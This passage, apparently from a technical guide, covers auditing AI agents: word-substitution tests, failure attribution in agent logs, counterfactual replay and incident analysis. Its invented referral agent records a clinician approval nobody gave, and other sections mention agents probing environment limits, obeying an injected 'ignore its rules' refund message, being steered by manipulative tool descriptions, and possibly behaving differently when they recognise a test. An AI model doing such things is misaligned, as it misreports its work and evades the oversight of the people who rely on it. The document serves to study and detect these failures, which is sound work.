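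Step 8 can use the framework in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), which divides a run into the user's prompt $X$, the agent's actions $A$, the feedback $Z$ from the environment and the agent's final report $Y$. The framework aims to estimate the report the user would have received from an edited prompt $X'$ under the same conditions. In the invented case, those conditions include the same free slots, so the agent needs to process both copies of a letter using identical copies of the booking system.

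An agent's memory can also carry a word's effect into later decisions. For example, the referral agent might save the note "anxious patient" after reading a letter, and that note could lower the patient's score next month even if the new letter doesn't contain "anxious". Each run in the audit should therefore start with a fresh copy of the memory, and a separate test should change the note.

### An audit of 200 letters

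Suppose the overseer runs 200 invented letters with and without "anxious":

| | Urgent without the word | Routine without the word |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent with the word** | 70 | 8 |
| **Routine with the word** | 22 | 100 |

The word moves 22 patients from urgent to routine and 8 from routine to urgent, so the share of urgent slots falls from 46% to 39%.

McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, checks whether a difference like this could be due to chance. It ignores the 170 letters whose slot stayed the same. If the word had no effect, each of the other 30 would be equally likely to go in either direction. With $b=22$ and $c=8$,

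$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{14^2}{30}\approx 6.53$$

which gives a $p$ value of about 0.01. If the word had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100 audits.

That would be fairly strong evidence if "anxious" were the only word tested. But if the overseer tested ten harmless words at the usual threshold of 0.05, she would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05/10=0.005$, and the result for "anxious" does not meet this stricter threshold.

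The word "anxious" may still be harmful even though it failed the threshold. A 95% confidence interval for the net change runs from about 2 to 12 points, so the effect could be small or very serious. The overseer could test "anxious" alone on a new, larger set of letters. If 500 letters produced the same rates, the statistic would be 16.3, well above the threshold.

She should not keep adding letters until the result passes, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues allow early stopping under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which requires very strong evidence at first and less as data accumulate. Together with a rule for dropping hopeless candidates, this saved about a third of the cost of testing everything in full.

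The unchanged runs also show how often the agent's bookings change by chance. Suppose the agent reads the same 200 letters twice and books a different slot for 12 of them. Some of the 30 changes in the audit would then have happened anyway, so it would be wrong to say that the word made 22 patients lose an urgent slot. The net figure of 14 is a better estimate of the word's effect, because chance changes tend to cancel out.

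McNemar's test also fails to detect changes that cancel out. If the word had moved 15 patients in each direction, the statistic would be 0, even though 30 changes would be far more than the 12 expected by chance. The word might be harming one group of patients while helping another. The overseer should therefore compare the total number of changes with the number expected by chance, as well as checking their balance.

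### Wording in medical messages

The closest published evidence on "anxious" is in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. Some messages came from a set of cancer patients' questions and others from a Reddit health forum. A language model rewrote messages in "uncertain" language, to imitate patients with health anxiety, or in "colourful" language, to sound more dramatic. Other changes swapped or removed gender, or added typing errors and extra spaces.

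The researchers gave the messages to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, and sampled three answers to each message from each model. They checked whether the advice changed on three points: managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, and using a resource such as a test. To allow for chance, they subtracted the rate at which advice changed when a model answered the unaltered message again.

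These are the results for managing at home, in percentage points above the chance rate:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

All nine kinds of change altered this advice significantly more often than chance, even after a Bonferroni correction. Overall accuracy on these written questions did not change, but wrongful reductions in care became more common. A robustness test that reported only average accuracy would have missed the problem.

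The models' diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points in simulated conversations. Gourabathina and colleagues did not use uncertain or colourful language in that test because clinicians, not patients, had written the cases.

The study shows that tone can matter, but it does not isolate the effect of any single word. A rewrite in uncertain language changes several words at once and makes the message slightly longer. Llama-3-8B both produced the rewrites and classified the advice, so its errors could affect both steps, although the researchers checked samples by hand. The tested models are old and gave advice without acting on it. Gourabathina and colleagues caution that they set out to show that answers change, not that a given edit will reliably change them in a particular direction.

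### Names and context in hiring

Hiring studies make smaller changes, often changing only a name. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in signals of race or gender. All the prompts included an instruction against bias. In simple tests, the differences in interview rates were close to zero.

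The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. With text from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

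Every gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, but none of its reasoning traces mentioned race or gender. Audits and planted-hint tests can both detect such an influence without relying on the trace.

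Arcuschin and colleagues searched for such influences without specifying them in advance. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and reported an attribute only if it changed decisions significantly and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the answers where the decision flipped. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate, for example, rose by 3.7 percentage points when a sentence said the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the relevant answers.

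The method also found less familiar influences, including Spanish fluency and formality of writing. Some of its smaller effects need confirming, because only 67% of the reported biases have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, even though they had passed a much stricter threshold.

Both studies describe the model as a screening agent or loan officer, but each case is a single decision. They show that a word can change a decision, but not how the effect develops over an agent's run.

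### Tool descriptions

Agents also read text that no user or patient wrote, such as descriptions of their tools. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a request and two tools that worked identically, one with its original description and the other with an edited one.

When the two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. To avoid mistaking this effect of position for an effect of wording, the researchers ran each of 258 requests in both orders, for 516 tests per edit.

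| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1: edited tool against original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited tool against original |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is the most effective and should be called whenever possible | 78.3% to 10.5% | 66.9% to 8.5% |
| The tool is actively maintained | 79.7% to 18.6% | 47.7% to 27.1% |
| Google developed the tool | 66.7% to 46.5% | 37.4% to 37.6% |
| Several additions combined | 75.6% to 6.2% | 69.6% to 6.2% |

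Each percentage is the share of cases in which the model used that tool correctly. The percentages can add up to more than 100% because a model may call both tools. GPT-4.1 responded to Google's name but Qwen2.5-7B did not, so an audit of one model is a poor guide to how another will behave.

Preferring a well-maintained tool is reasonable if the claim is true, but the models had no way to check it. The edits did little harm in this experiment because either tool could do the job. Such edits would matter more if the invented referral agent had to choose between two clinical guidelines and the publisher of the worse one described it as the most authoritative. Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording would only partly solve the problem, and that agents need reliable information about how tools have performed.

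### Product presentation

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed agents eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, with 500 scenarios in each of eight product categories. Because these attributes varied independently, the researchers could estimate the influence of each one separately with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice.

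In that model, a coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds of choosing a product by $e^\beta$. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge "Overall Pick" has a coefficient of 1.06, so it multiplies the odds by $e^{1.06}\approx2.89$. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. The badge raises the odds to about 0.321, which is a 24.3% chance.

The same badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to about 8% or 9% for all three models. The agents also preferred cheaper and better-rated products, which is warranted, but the effect of position is harder to defend. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it, and telling the agents to ignore position did not substantially reduce such effects.

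Allouah and colleagues also tested wording by having a second AI system rewrite the description of one product per category, without inventing features. The shopping agents made 200 choices before and after the change. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The effect varied a lot around the averages. In 18 of the 24 combinations of product category and model, the new description made no significant difference. In the other six, the gain ranged from 9.0 to 23.6 points. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of 24 tests would be significant by chance, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all six.

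### Wording effects in longer runs

*Read and Ignore* (2026) examined what agents do when they have a lot of freedom and little instruction. As a check, the study reworded two prompts in two ways each, keeping the meaning the same, and ran two models ten times on each version. With the original wording, one model probed the boundaries of its environment in 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run, but this fell to between 0.0 and 0.1 with the rewording. For Llama, it rose from 0.13 to between 0.6 and 1.0.

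The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 80 runs in total, but an overseer who tested just the first wording could badly misjudge how often an agent tests its limits.

Changing one word can also determine whether an agent acts at all. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of coding requests for each of seven models. The requests in each pair differed only in the verb, such as "write" or "discuss". The model called a tool for the first and replied in text for the second. Much of this sensitivity is warranted, because writing code and discussing it are different tasks. The researchers kept only pairs that showed the contrast, so the experiment does not measure how often a verb has this effect.

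Their work inside the model Qwen3-8B is more informative about long runs. They found a pattern of internal activity that separated the two kinds of request. Removing it while the model processed short coding prompts stopped every tool call. In customer-service runs with thousands of words of context, removing it stopped 36.7% of calls, compared with 1.5% for a random change of equal size. The same mechanism was present in the longer runs but had a much weaker effect, so the size of an effect measured in a short prompt may not be the same in a full run.

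How easily a suggestion changes an agent's action also varies within a run. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted into an agent's reasoning a sentence that named its second-choice action as correct. The agent switched in every case where its probability of taking its original action was below 70%, but in only 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 95%. They also inserted a neutral sentence of similar form as a control, to separate the effect of the suggestion from that of any interruption.

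For the referral agent, this suggests testing letters with scores near 60 as well as clear cases. A word that shifts the score by 9 points can change the slot only if the score is within 9 points of the threshold. Comparing scores rather than slots would reveal the shift in the other letters too.

### Objections to testing by substitution

Critics can object that changing a word often changes more than the auditor intended. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), a study of hiring, acknowledges that names can signal age, class and region as well as race and gender. Deleting "anxious" may likewise remove real information about a patient. Some edits are also unnatural. Tests by Arcuschin and colleagues include a candidate whose name changes from "Neil" to "Neila" and a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

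No single edit avoids this problem, so an auditor should try several. In the hiring tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, different ways of signalling gender gave different results for the same model. If deleting "anxious", replacing it with "worried" and moving it to another sentence all have different effects, the auditor should hesitate to attribute them to the feeling the word describes. She can also ask clinicians, without telling them the agent's decisions, whether the two letters in a pair describe equally urgent cases. A neutral edit, such as deleting "pleasant", would show how much any small deletion changes the score.

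Evidence from inside a model can sometimes help identify what an edit signals. Karvonen and Marks added college affiliations to anonymous CVs and found that models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. A college could signal prestige or region as well as race, so they used separate data to find directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender. They then moved the activity to a neutral midpoint along those directions. This greatly reduced the gap, which suggests the models were responding to race.

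Testing words one at a time can also miss effects that appear only in combination, as the hiring gaps did when company details were added. As with the Shapley value, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test each one. An auditor can instead include or omit each word at random in every letter, much as Allouah and colleagues varied the features of their products, and use the same runs to estimate the effects of single words and selected pairs. If "anxious" lowered the rate of urgent slots by 2 points in most letters but by 12 in letters that also mentioned a previous visit, the extra 10 points would be the effect of the combination. Estimating such differences takes many more letters than estimating the effect of one word.

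An agent might also recognise a test and act more carefully than usual. Matched pairs do not solve this, because the agent would treat both letters with the same care and the word's effect would disappear. Recognising the test could explain the difference between Karvonen and Marks's simple and realistic tests, but they did not measure whether the models did so, and the added details could have affected the decisions in other ways. Mixing real past letters with ordinary referrals and connecting the agent to a copy of the booking system would make recognition less likely but could not rule it out.

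An overseer cannot test every word, and Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that other effective edits may remain undiscovered. It makes sense to start with words that are common in the letters, that attribution has picked out, or that appear in complaints, especially where a wrong decision would do serious harm.

### Interpreting a clean audit

A clean audit means the chosen changes had no detectable unwarranted effect. How reassuring this is depends on the number of cases. Suppose the overseer tests the word "worried" on 200 letters, and the change moves 13 patients from urgent to routine and 11 the other way. The net change is 1 point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point benefit to a 6-point harm. An effect as large as the 3.7 points that Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion, using 2,500 loan applications, could easily go unnoticed.

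If no slot changed in 200 letters, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.5%, or up to 300 changed slots a year in a hospital with 20,000 similar referrals. The overseer should report the largest effect the audit could have missed, so that clinicians can decide whether it would be acceptable.

The result also applies only to the words, kinds of letter and agent version tested. Allouah and colleagues found that the shopping agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. A hospital should therefore repeat at least part of its audit whenever the model, the instructions or the tool descriptions change.

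## Locating the step where a run went wrong

A sensitivity audit covers many cases, but an overseer investigating one bad run has to decide which mistake to correct when the log may contain several. Researchers call this failure attribution. Unlike the attribution described earlier, which concerns parts of an input, it assigns blame to the steps of a run.

### Four meanings of "where it went wrong"

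| Candidate | Meaning | In the invented referral run |
|---|---|---|
| Visible symptom | The step at which the bad outcome can be seen | Step 7, the routine booking |
| First breach | The earliest step that breaks a stated rule | Step 6, the approval nobody gave |
| Decisive error | The earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success | Step 2, the old record |
| Inevitable failure | The earliest step after which no continuation can succeed | Step 7, the routine booking |

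The symptom is usually the easiest of these to find. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it as the mismatch with the task that becomes observable at the end, such as a wrong answer. They note that a much earlier error may have caused it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give the standard definition of a decisive error, for systems in which several agents take turns. Let $Z(\tau)=1$ if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results from correcting the action of agent $i$, who acted at step $t$. The difference $Z(\tau)-Z(\tau^{(i,t)})$ is 1 only if the correction turns failure into success. The decisive error is at the earliest step where it does:

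$$t_{\mathrm{dec}}=\min\bigl\{t:\ Z(\tau)-Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=1\bigr\}$$

The invented run failed because the patient needed an urgent slot and got a routine one. If the record at step 2 had been current, the score would have been 64 and the patient would have got an urgent slot. Step 1 contains no mistake, so the decisive error is at step 2.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the step at which failure becomes inevitable. Let $\mathcal{T}_{\le t}$ be the run up to step $t$, $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})$ the set of ways it could feasibly continue, and $\Omega=1$ if the completed run succeeds. The failure step is

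$$t^*=\min\bigl\{t:\ \Omega(\mathcal{T}_{\le t}\oplus\mathcal{T}')=0\ \text{ for every } \mathcal{T}'\in\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})\bigr\}$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two parts of the run. After the false approval at step 6, the invented agent could still have asked again, and a clinician might have noticed the missing blood result. The booking at step 7 ended that possibility. If the hospital's software allowed only one request, failure would have become inevitable at step 6.

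Different agents can be at fault under the two definitions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one agent makes up a fact, and a fact-checking agent misses it two steps later. Chen and colleagues blame the checker because the run was recoverable until then. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent made the decisive error, because correcting the made-up fact would also have saved the run. The labelling instructions in *SearchAuditor* (2026) also differ from Chen and colleagues' definition. Under those instructions, a step can be decisive even if recovery remained possible, since almost any failed run could in theory have been rescued later.

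An overseer trying to rescue a run in progress needs to know when it can no longer be rescued, but an engineer trying to prevent the error needs to know where it began. Neither definition identifies step 6 in the invented agent's run, and repairing only step 2 would leave the false approval in place for the next patient.

### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues also built a dataset, Who&When, to test whether language models can find decisive errors. It contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems, and people designed the other, a team of five agents called Magentic-One. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

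The researchers had GPT-4o search each log in three ways:

- **Whole log at once:** the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log in order and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- **Repeated halving:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then searches that half in the same way until one step is left.

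These are the averages of tests with and without the correct answer to the question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step, generated systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent at fault, and going step by step worked best for finding the step where the run went wrong. But logs from the generated systems had at most ten steps, so guessing the step at random worked almost as well. On the longest Magentic-One logs, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy in finding the step.

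Long runs are a particular problem for the step-by-step method because a false alarm ends the search. If a model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has a 23% chance of getting through the 29 sound steps before an error at step 30. With halving, one wrong choice early on discards the half that contains the error.

The methods' results were more useful in aggregate than for single runs. Across the Magentic-One logs, the experts and all three methods attributed the most failures to the same agent. An overseer could use such counts to decide which agent to inspect first, even if she could not trust the result for any single run.

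### Benchmarks and methods from 2026

The 2025 figures are now history, but newer ones are hard to compare with them because the data and the available evidence differ.

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to resolve reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has the full record of 220 failed runs, including prompts and the history each agent could see. When GPT-4o read whole logs, having the full record instead of outputs alone raised the share of cases where it found the right step from 16% to 28%. In the invented run, a log of outputs would show the score of 52 but not the old record behind it.

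Early errors were still hard to find. In Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o located 52% of errors in the last third of the run but only 8% in the first third.

| Work | Test | Evidence and training | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | Outputs only | 14.2% (step by step) |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | TraceElephant | Full record and correct answer | 30.3%, or 33.3% with replay |
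| Jiang and colleagues, August 2026 | TracerTraj | Trained on 3,208 runs from the same collection | 63.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, August 2026 | Who&When | No further training | 20.1% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When | Outputs only | 50.0% (generated), 32.8% (Magentic-One) |

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure in *ASCon*, for a small model they trained to score steps and agents. The model's accuracy fell to 20.1% on Who&When, where random guessing gets about 14%. Its scores were more useful as an aid to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Adding them to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

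Liao and colleagues start at the final symptom and work backwards through the steps that supplied information to it. They then use a language model to mark where an error entered, spread or was corrected, and to search separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces up to four candidates for where the run went wrong, and they use the model to estimate which correction would have made the run succeed.

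That is a large improvement on the same data, and Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4o. However, nobody replayed the runs, so the final check relies on the model's output. The method also includes rules for dividing responsibility, for instance between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out, so some of the gain may come from matching the conventions of the experts who labelled Who&When.

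*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows that labels for the failing step can mislead. In its tests, a rule that always named the last step, without reading any of the run, matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. Many failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal. No step in these runs made failure inevitable, so by convention the label went to the step where the agent stopped.

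They then replayed 596 failures in customer-service tasks and found only 66 (11%) in which a particular action had made the goal unreachable. The last-step rule did little better than chance on failures with a confirmed step. They recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best such rule from every reported score. The best rule depends on the system. Chen and colleagues found that errors in Magentic-One and a coding agent clustered in the early steps.

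### Testing a step by replay

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected error by correcting it, so it does not depend on an expert's label. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses it to search for the smallest repair that makes a failed run succeed. The basic procedure is:

1. Restore the agent and its surroundings to their state just before the suspect step.
2. Replace the action at that step with a corrected one.
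3. Let the agent finish the run on its own.
4. Repeat this several times and record how often the run succeeds.
5. Do the same with the original action, as a control.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this into a score. If $Y_j(t,a)$ is 1 when replay $j$ succeeds after action $a$ at step $t$, the estimated effect of replacing the original action $a_t$ with $a'$ is

$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a')-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

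The control matters because agents sometimes recover without help. When Canale and Soulis replayed failed runs from random steps with nothing corrected, 27.7% of the replays succeeded.

Suppose the overseer of the invented agent replays step 2 with the current record 20 times, and the patient gets an urgent slot in 18 of those replays. In 20 replays with the old record, the patient gets an urgent slot 3 times. The estimated effect is $0.90-0.15=0.75$, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.20.

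Canale and Soulis used a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. They showed 62 failed runs to 13 recent models and let each model change one action per run. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Every model failed to repair the same five runs.

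One run of 44 steps failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Most models rewrote the email at step 43, after which all five replays typically succeeded, compared with one of five for the control. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, after which three of five replays succeeded, compared with none for the control. Changing a refund at step 42 reduced the number of successful replays from three of five to none. The same failure can therefore have more than one effective repair, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a good place to repair a run may not be where the problem started.

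### Following the chance of success

An investigator who doesn't suspect a particular step can replay the run from every step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the prefix value, $V(h_t)$, as the chance of success after step $t$, where $h_t$ is the history so far. The drop at a step is $\Delta_t=V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t)$, and the paper calls the step with the largest drop decisive.

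Here are possible values for the invented referral run, where success means an urgent slot. The steps left out do not change the value.

| Point in the run | Chance of success | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | |
| After step 2 (old record) | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| After step 5 (score of 52) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After step 6 (false approval) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| After step 7 (routine booking) | 0.00 | 0.02 |

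Most of the loss comes at step 2. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion if the loss is more gradual.

Shen and colleagues also replace strict inevitability with a statistical test. A language model picks its words partly at random, so there is nearly always some small chance of recovery until an irreversible action removes it. They define the point of no return as the step from which they can be 95% confident that the chance of success stays at or below 0.15. If 24 replays from the end of step 6 all failed, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success would be about 0.10. The point of no return would then be step 6, one step before failure became strictly inevitable.

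They measured 47 failed runs of a coding agent in this way, using an average of 331 replays per run, and compared the results with the steps that four OpenAI models named as the first mistake. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. At 64 of the 95 different steps the models named, that chance did not measurably fall.

Some of this disagreement is expected, because the models were told to find the earliest mistake, which may not be the most damaging one. The measurements are also noisy. With 16 replays on each side of a step and a success rate near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, so a real drop of 0.1 could easily be missed. Shen and colleagues measured both ends of the largest drop with at least 32 replays in only 13 of the 47 runs.

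The models' answers also did poorly on a practical test, in which a controller could abandon a run that was going badly and start the task again. Using the measured values to choose when to restart raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, whereas restarting at the step a model had named lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. But measuring those values took hundreds of replays per run, too many for most overseers to do routinely.

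### Randomness, changed surroundings and irreversible actions

Replaying a step also reruns every later step, so a mistake made later may not recur. If the overseer reruns the invented agent from step 1, the agent may fetch the current record this time, and the success rate will be 0.80. Step 1 will then look like the cause even though it contained no mistake.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this by blaming the latest step where letting the agent decide again still makes a statistically clear difference. The blamed step can depend on the number of replays. In the table above, a second try succeeds 10% of the time at step 6 and 2% of the time at step 7. A few replays might miss both effects, but a few hundred would probably detect them, which would move the blame from step 2 to the end of the run.

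Fixing the model's random settings does not always remove the variation. Shah notes that commercial services can give different answers to the same input, even at the setting meant to prevent this, because of how they batch requests. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed did give identical answers when rerun.

The agent's surroundings can change as well. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, points out that a log's text cannot restore hidden state or an outside service that has since changed. In the invented case, the sign-off system might be working again by the time the overseer investigates. The clinician would answer, the false approval would not appear, and the overseer could wrongly conclude that the fault was gone. To avoid this mistake, she needs to recreate the timeout.

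Even in isolated software environments, Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs exactly. They dropped the others, which avoids false comparisons but leaves out runs in unpredictable environments. Canale and Soulis avoided the problem by using a simulation that always responds the same way, and they checked every earlier observation before making a change.

Irreversible actions limit the use of replay in practice. The 40 replays of the invented run would make up to 40 real appointments unless the overseer used a copy of the booking system. A copy can accept bookings, but it cannot show what a clinician would have done with a second request. Shah excludes tools with real side effects.

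A shorter replay takes less compute and is less noisy, but it shows less of the run. When Chen and colleagues replayed a corrected step, they checked only the next three steps for improvement in the agent's behaviour. After a correction at step 2 of the invented run, they would see the new score at step 5 but not the slot.

### Runs with more than one culprit

Searching for one decisive error can give a poor account of a run with several. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a model to name a single critical step and to prefer the earliest of similar candidates. In the invented run, at least two faults lowered the score: the old record at step 2 and the model's reaction to the word "anxious" at step 5. The earlier replays showed that correcting either one gets the patient an urgent slot, so step 2 counts as the decisive error only because it came first.

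These are joint causes, since the patient lost the slot only because both things went wrong. Shah notes that if an investigator tests each step while leaving the other fault in place, each appears fully responsible, and the blame adds up to about twice the harm. He uses Shapley values to divide the blame between the steps. In an artificial example with two equal causes, the shares were 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples like this, so it is unclear how well it works on real agent runs.

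Backup causes create the opposite problem. Suppose another patient scores 45, and correcting either fault raises the score to 55, but correcting both raises it to 65. Either fault alone keeps the patient below 60, so a replay that corrects one step at a time finds no decisive error. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that every action after the corrected one is also right. Step 2 is then decisive, but the agent would not really behave that way. An investigator can test corrections in pairs, although a run of 60 steps has 1,770 pairs.

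Agents also repair some of their own mistakes, and the repaired mistakes should not count as causes of a failure. Shen and colleagues included ten successful runs in the set they gave the models to label. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in eight of them. A human expert with the same instructions marked a mistake in one, so many of the models' labels were probably false alarms. Correcting even a real mistake would not have turned a failure into a success, because these runs had already succeeded.

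Faults that an agent always has are the hardest to see in a plot of its chance of success at each step. The prefix value measures how well the agent usually does from a given point, so a mistake it makes every time already lowers the value before the agent makes it. In the table for the invented run, the drop at step 5 is only 0.05, although removing the effect of "anxious" would have got the patient an urgent slot. Replaying the same agent shows where this run turned out worse than usual, but to find a fault that is always present, the overseer has to change the agent or correct its action and see whether the result improves.

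### Deviations in runs that succeed

In these benchmarks, a run succeeds if it produces the right answer, passes the tests or leaves the database in the right state. A run that succeeds by breaking a rule has $Z=0$, so by definition it has no decisive error. The unapproved $2,580 refund described earlier would count as a success. The accuracy figures above therefore do not measure how often a method would find the step at which a successful run broke a rule.

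Finding a rule breach in a run that completed its task could be harder than finding the step that caused a failure, because the investigator can't work backwards from a failed outcome as Liao and colleagues do. It could also be easier, because the investigator can compare each action with a written rule. Researchers could find out by planting known breaches in runs that complete their tasks, which the airline experiment with rubrics did not do.

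The definition is easy to adapt by setting $Z=1$ whenever a run breaks a rule. Shah's software already lets the investigator choose the outcome, and his main example is an agent that pays a refund because a customer tells it in a message to ignore its rules. But the earliest-error rule can still lead to the wrong repair. In the invented run, step 2 broke no rule, but the earliest-error rule would pick it again because a score based on the current record needs no approval.

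To investigate the deviation, the overseer should start with the first breach and recreate its conditions. She could keep the score at 52, make the request time out and replay step 6 alone. If the agent records "approved" in 19 of 20 replays, the hospital has a fault that will affect other patients, even those with up-to-date records.

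## Investigating why an agent departed from safe behaviour

If replays confirm the false approval at step 6 of the invented referral run, the hospital knows where the agent deviates but not why, and the right fix depends on the reason.

### Levels of cause

The reason could lie at any of four levels.

| Level | Possible cause in the invented run | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation and instructions | The request timed out, and the agent's instructions do not mention timeouts | The hospital |
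| The agent's reasoning | The agent treated silence as consent | Nobody directly |
| Training | In practice tasks every request got an approval, and the model earned rewards for finishing | The model's developer |
| The organisation's safeguards | The booking system accepts bookings without a clinician's signature | The hospital |

All four could be true at once, and more than one could count as a root cause. Requiring a signature would stop unapproved bookings, but the agent might still treat silence as consent elsewhere, for example when a pharmacy does not answer a question about a prescription. Changing the training would help every organisation that uses the model, but it would take longest and the hospital cannot do it.

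The agent's reasoning is the level closest to the booking, and often the easiest to read about because the agent writes a trace. An investigation is also most likely to stop too early at this level. For example, "the agent treated silence as consent" describes the mistake but doesn't identify anything the hospital could change.

### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other fields with long experience of accidents. One of these, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, sorts the causes of aircraft accidents into organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions that made an unsafe act likely, and the act itself. The version for agents has three categories:

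- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, human feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task, such as a vague request, a tool that fails or a web page with malicious text.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose well or to carry out the choice.

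Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as the last step in the causal chain, produced by the other two kinds of factor. They stress that they use the term for visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

In the invented run, the timeout is a contextual factor and the missing instruction is a system factor. The false approval could be a failure of understanding or a bad choice, and the log alone is not enough to tell which. The framework produces hypotheses like these and lists the records needed to test them. None of its categories covers the people who supervise an agent, although the aviation system has a level for supervision. An investigator who followed the list closely could therefore miss that somebody ignored an alarm.

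The records fall into three groups. Some should go into every incident report, and the developer or operator should keep the rest in case an investigator asks for them.

| Records | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted log, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and of each other component, including reasoning traces and times |
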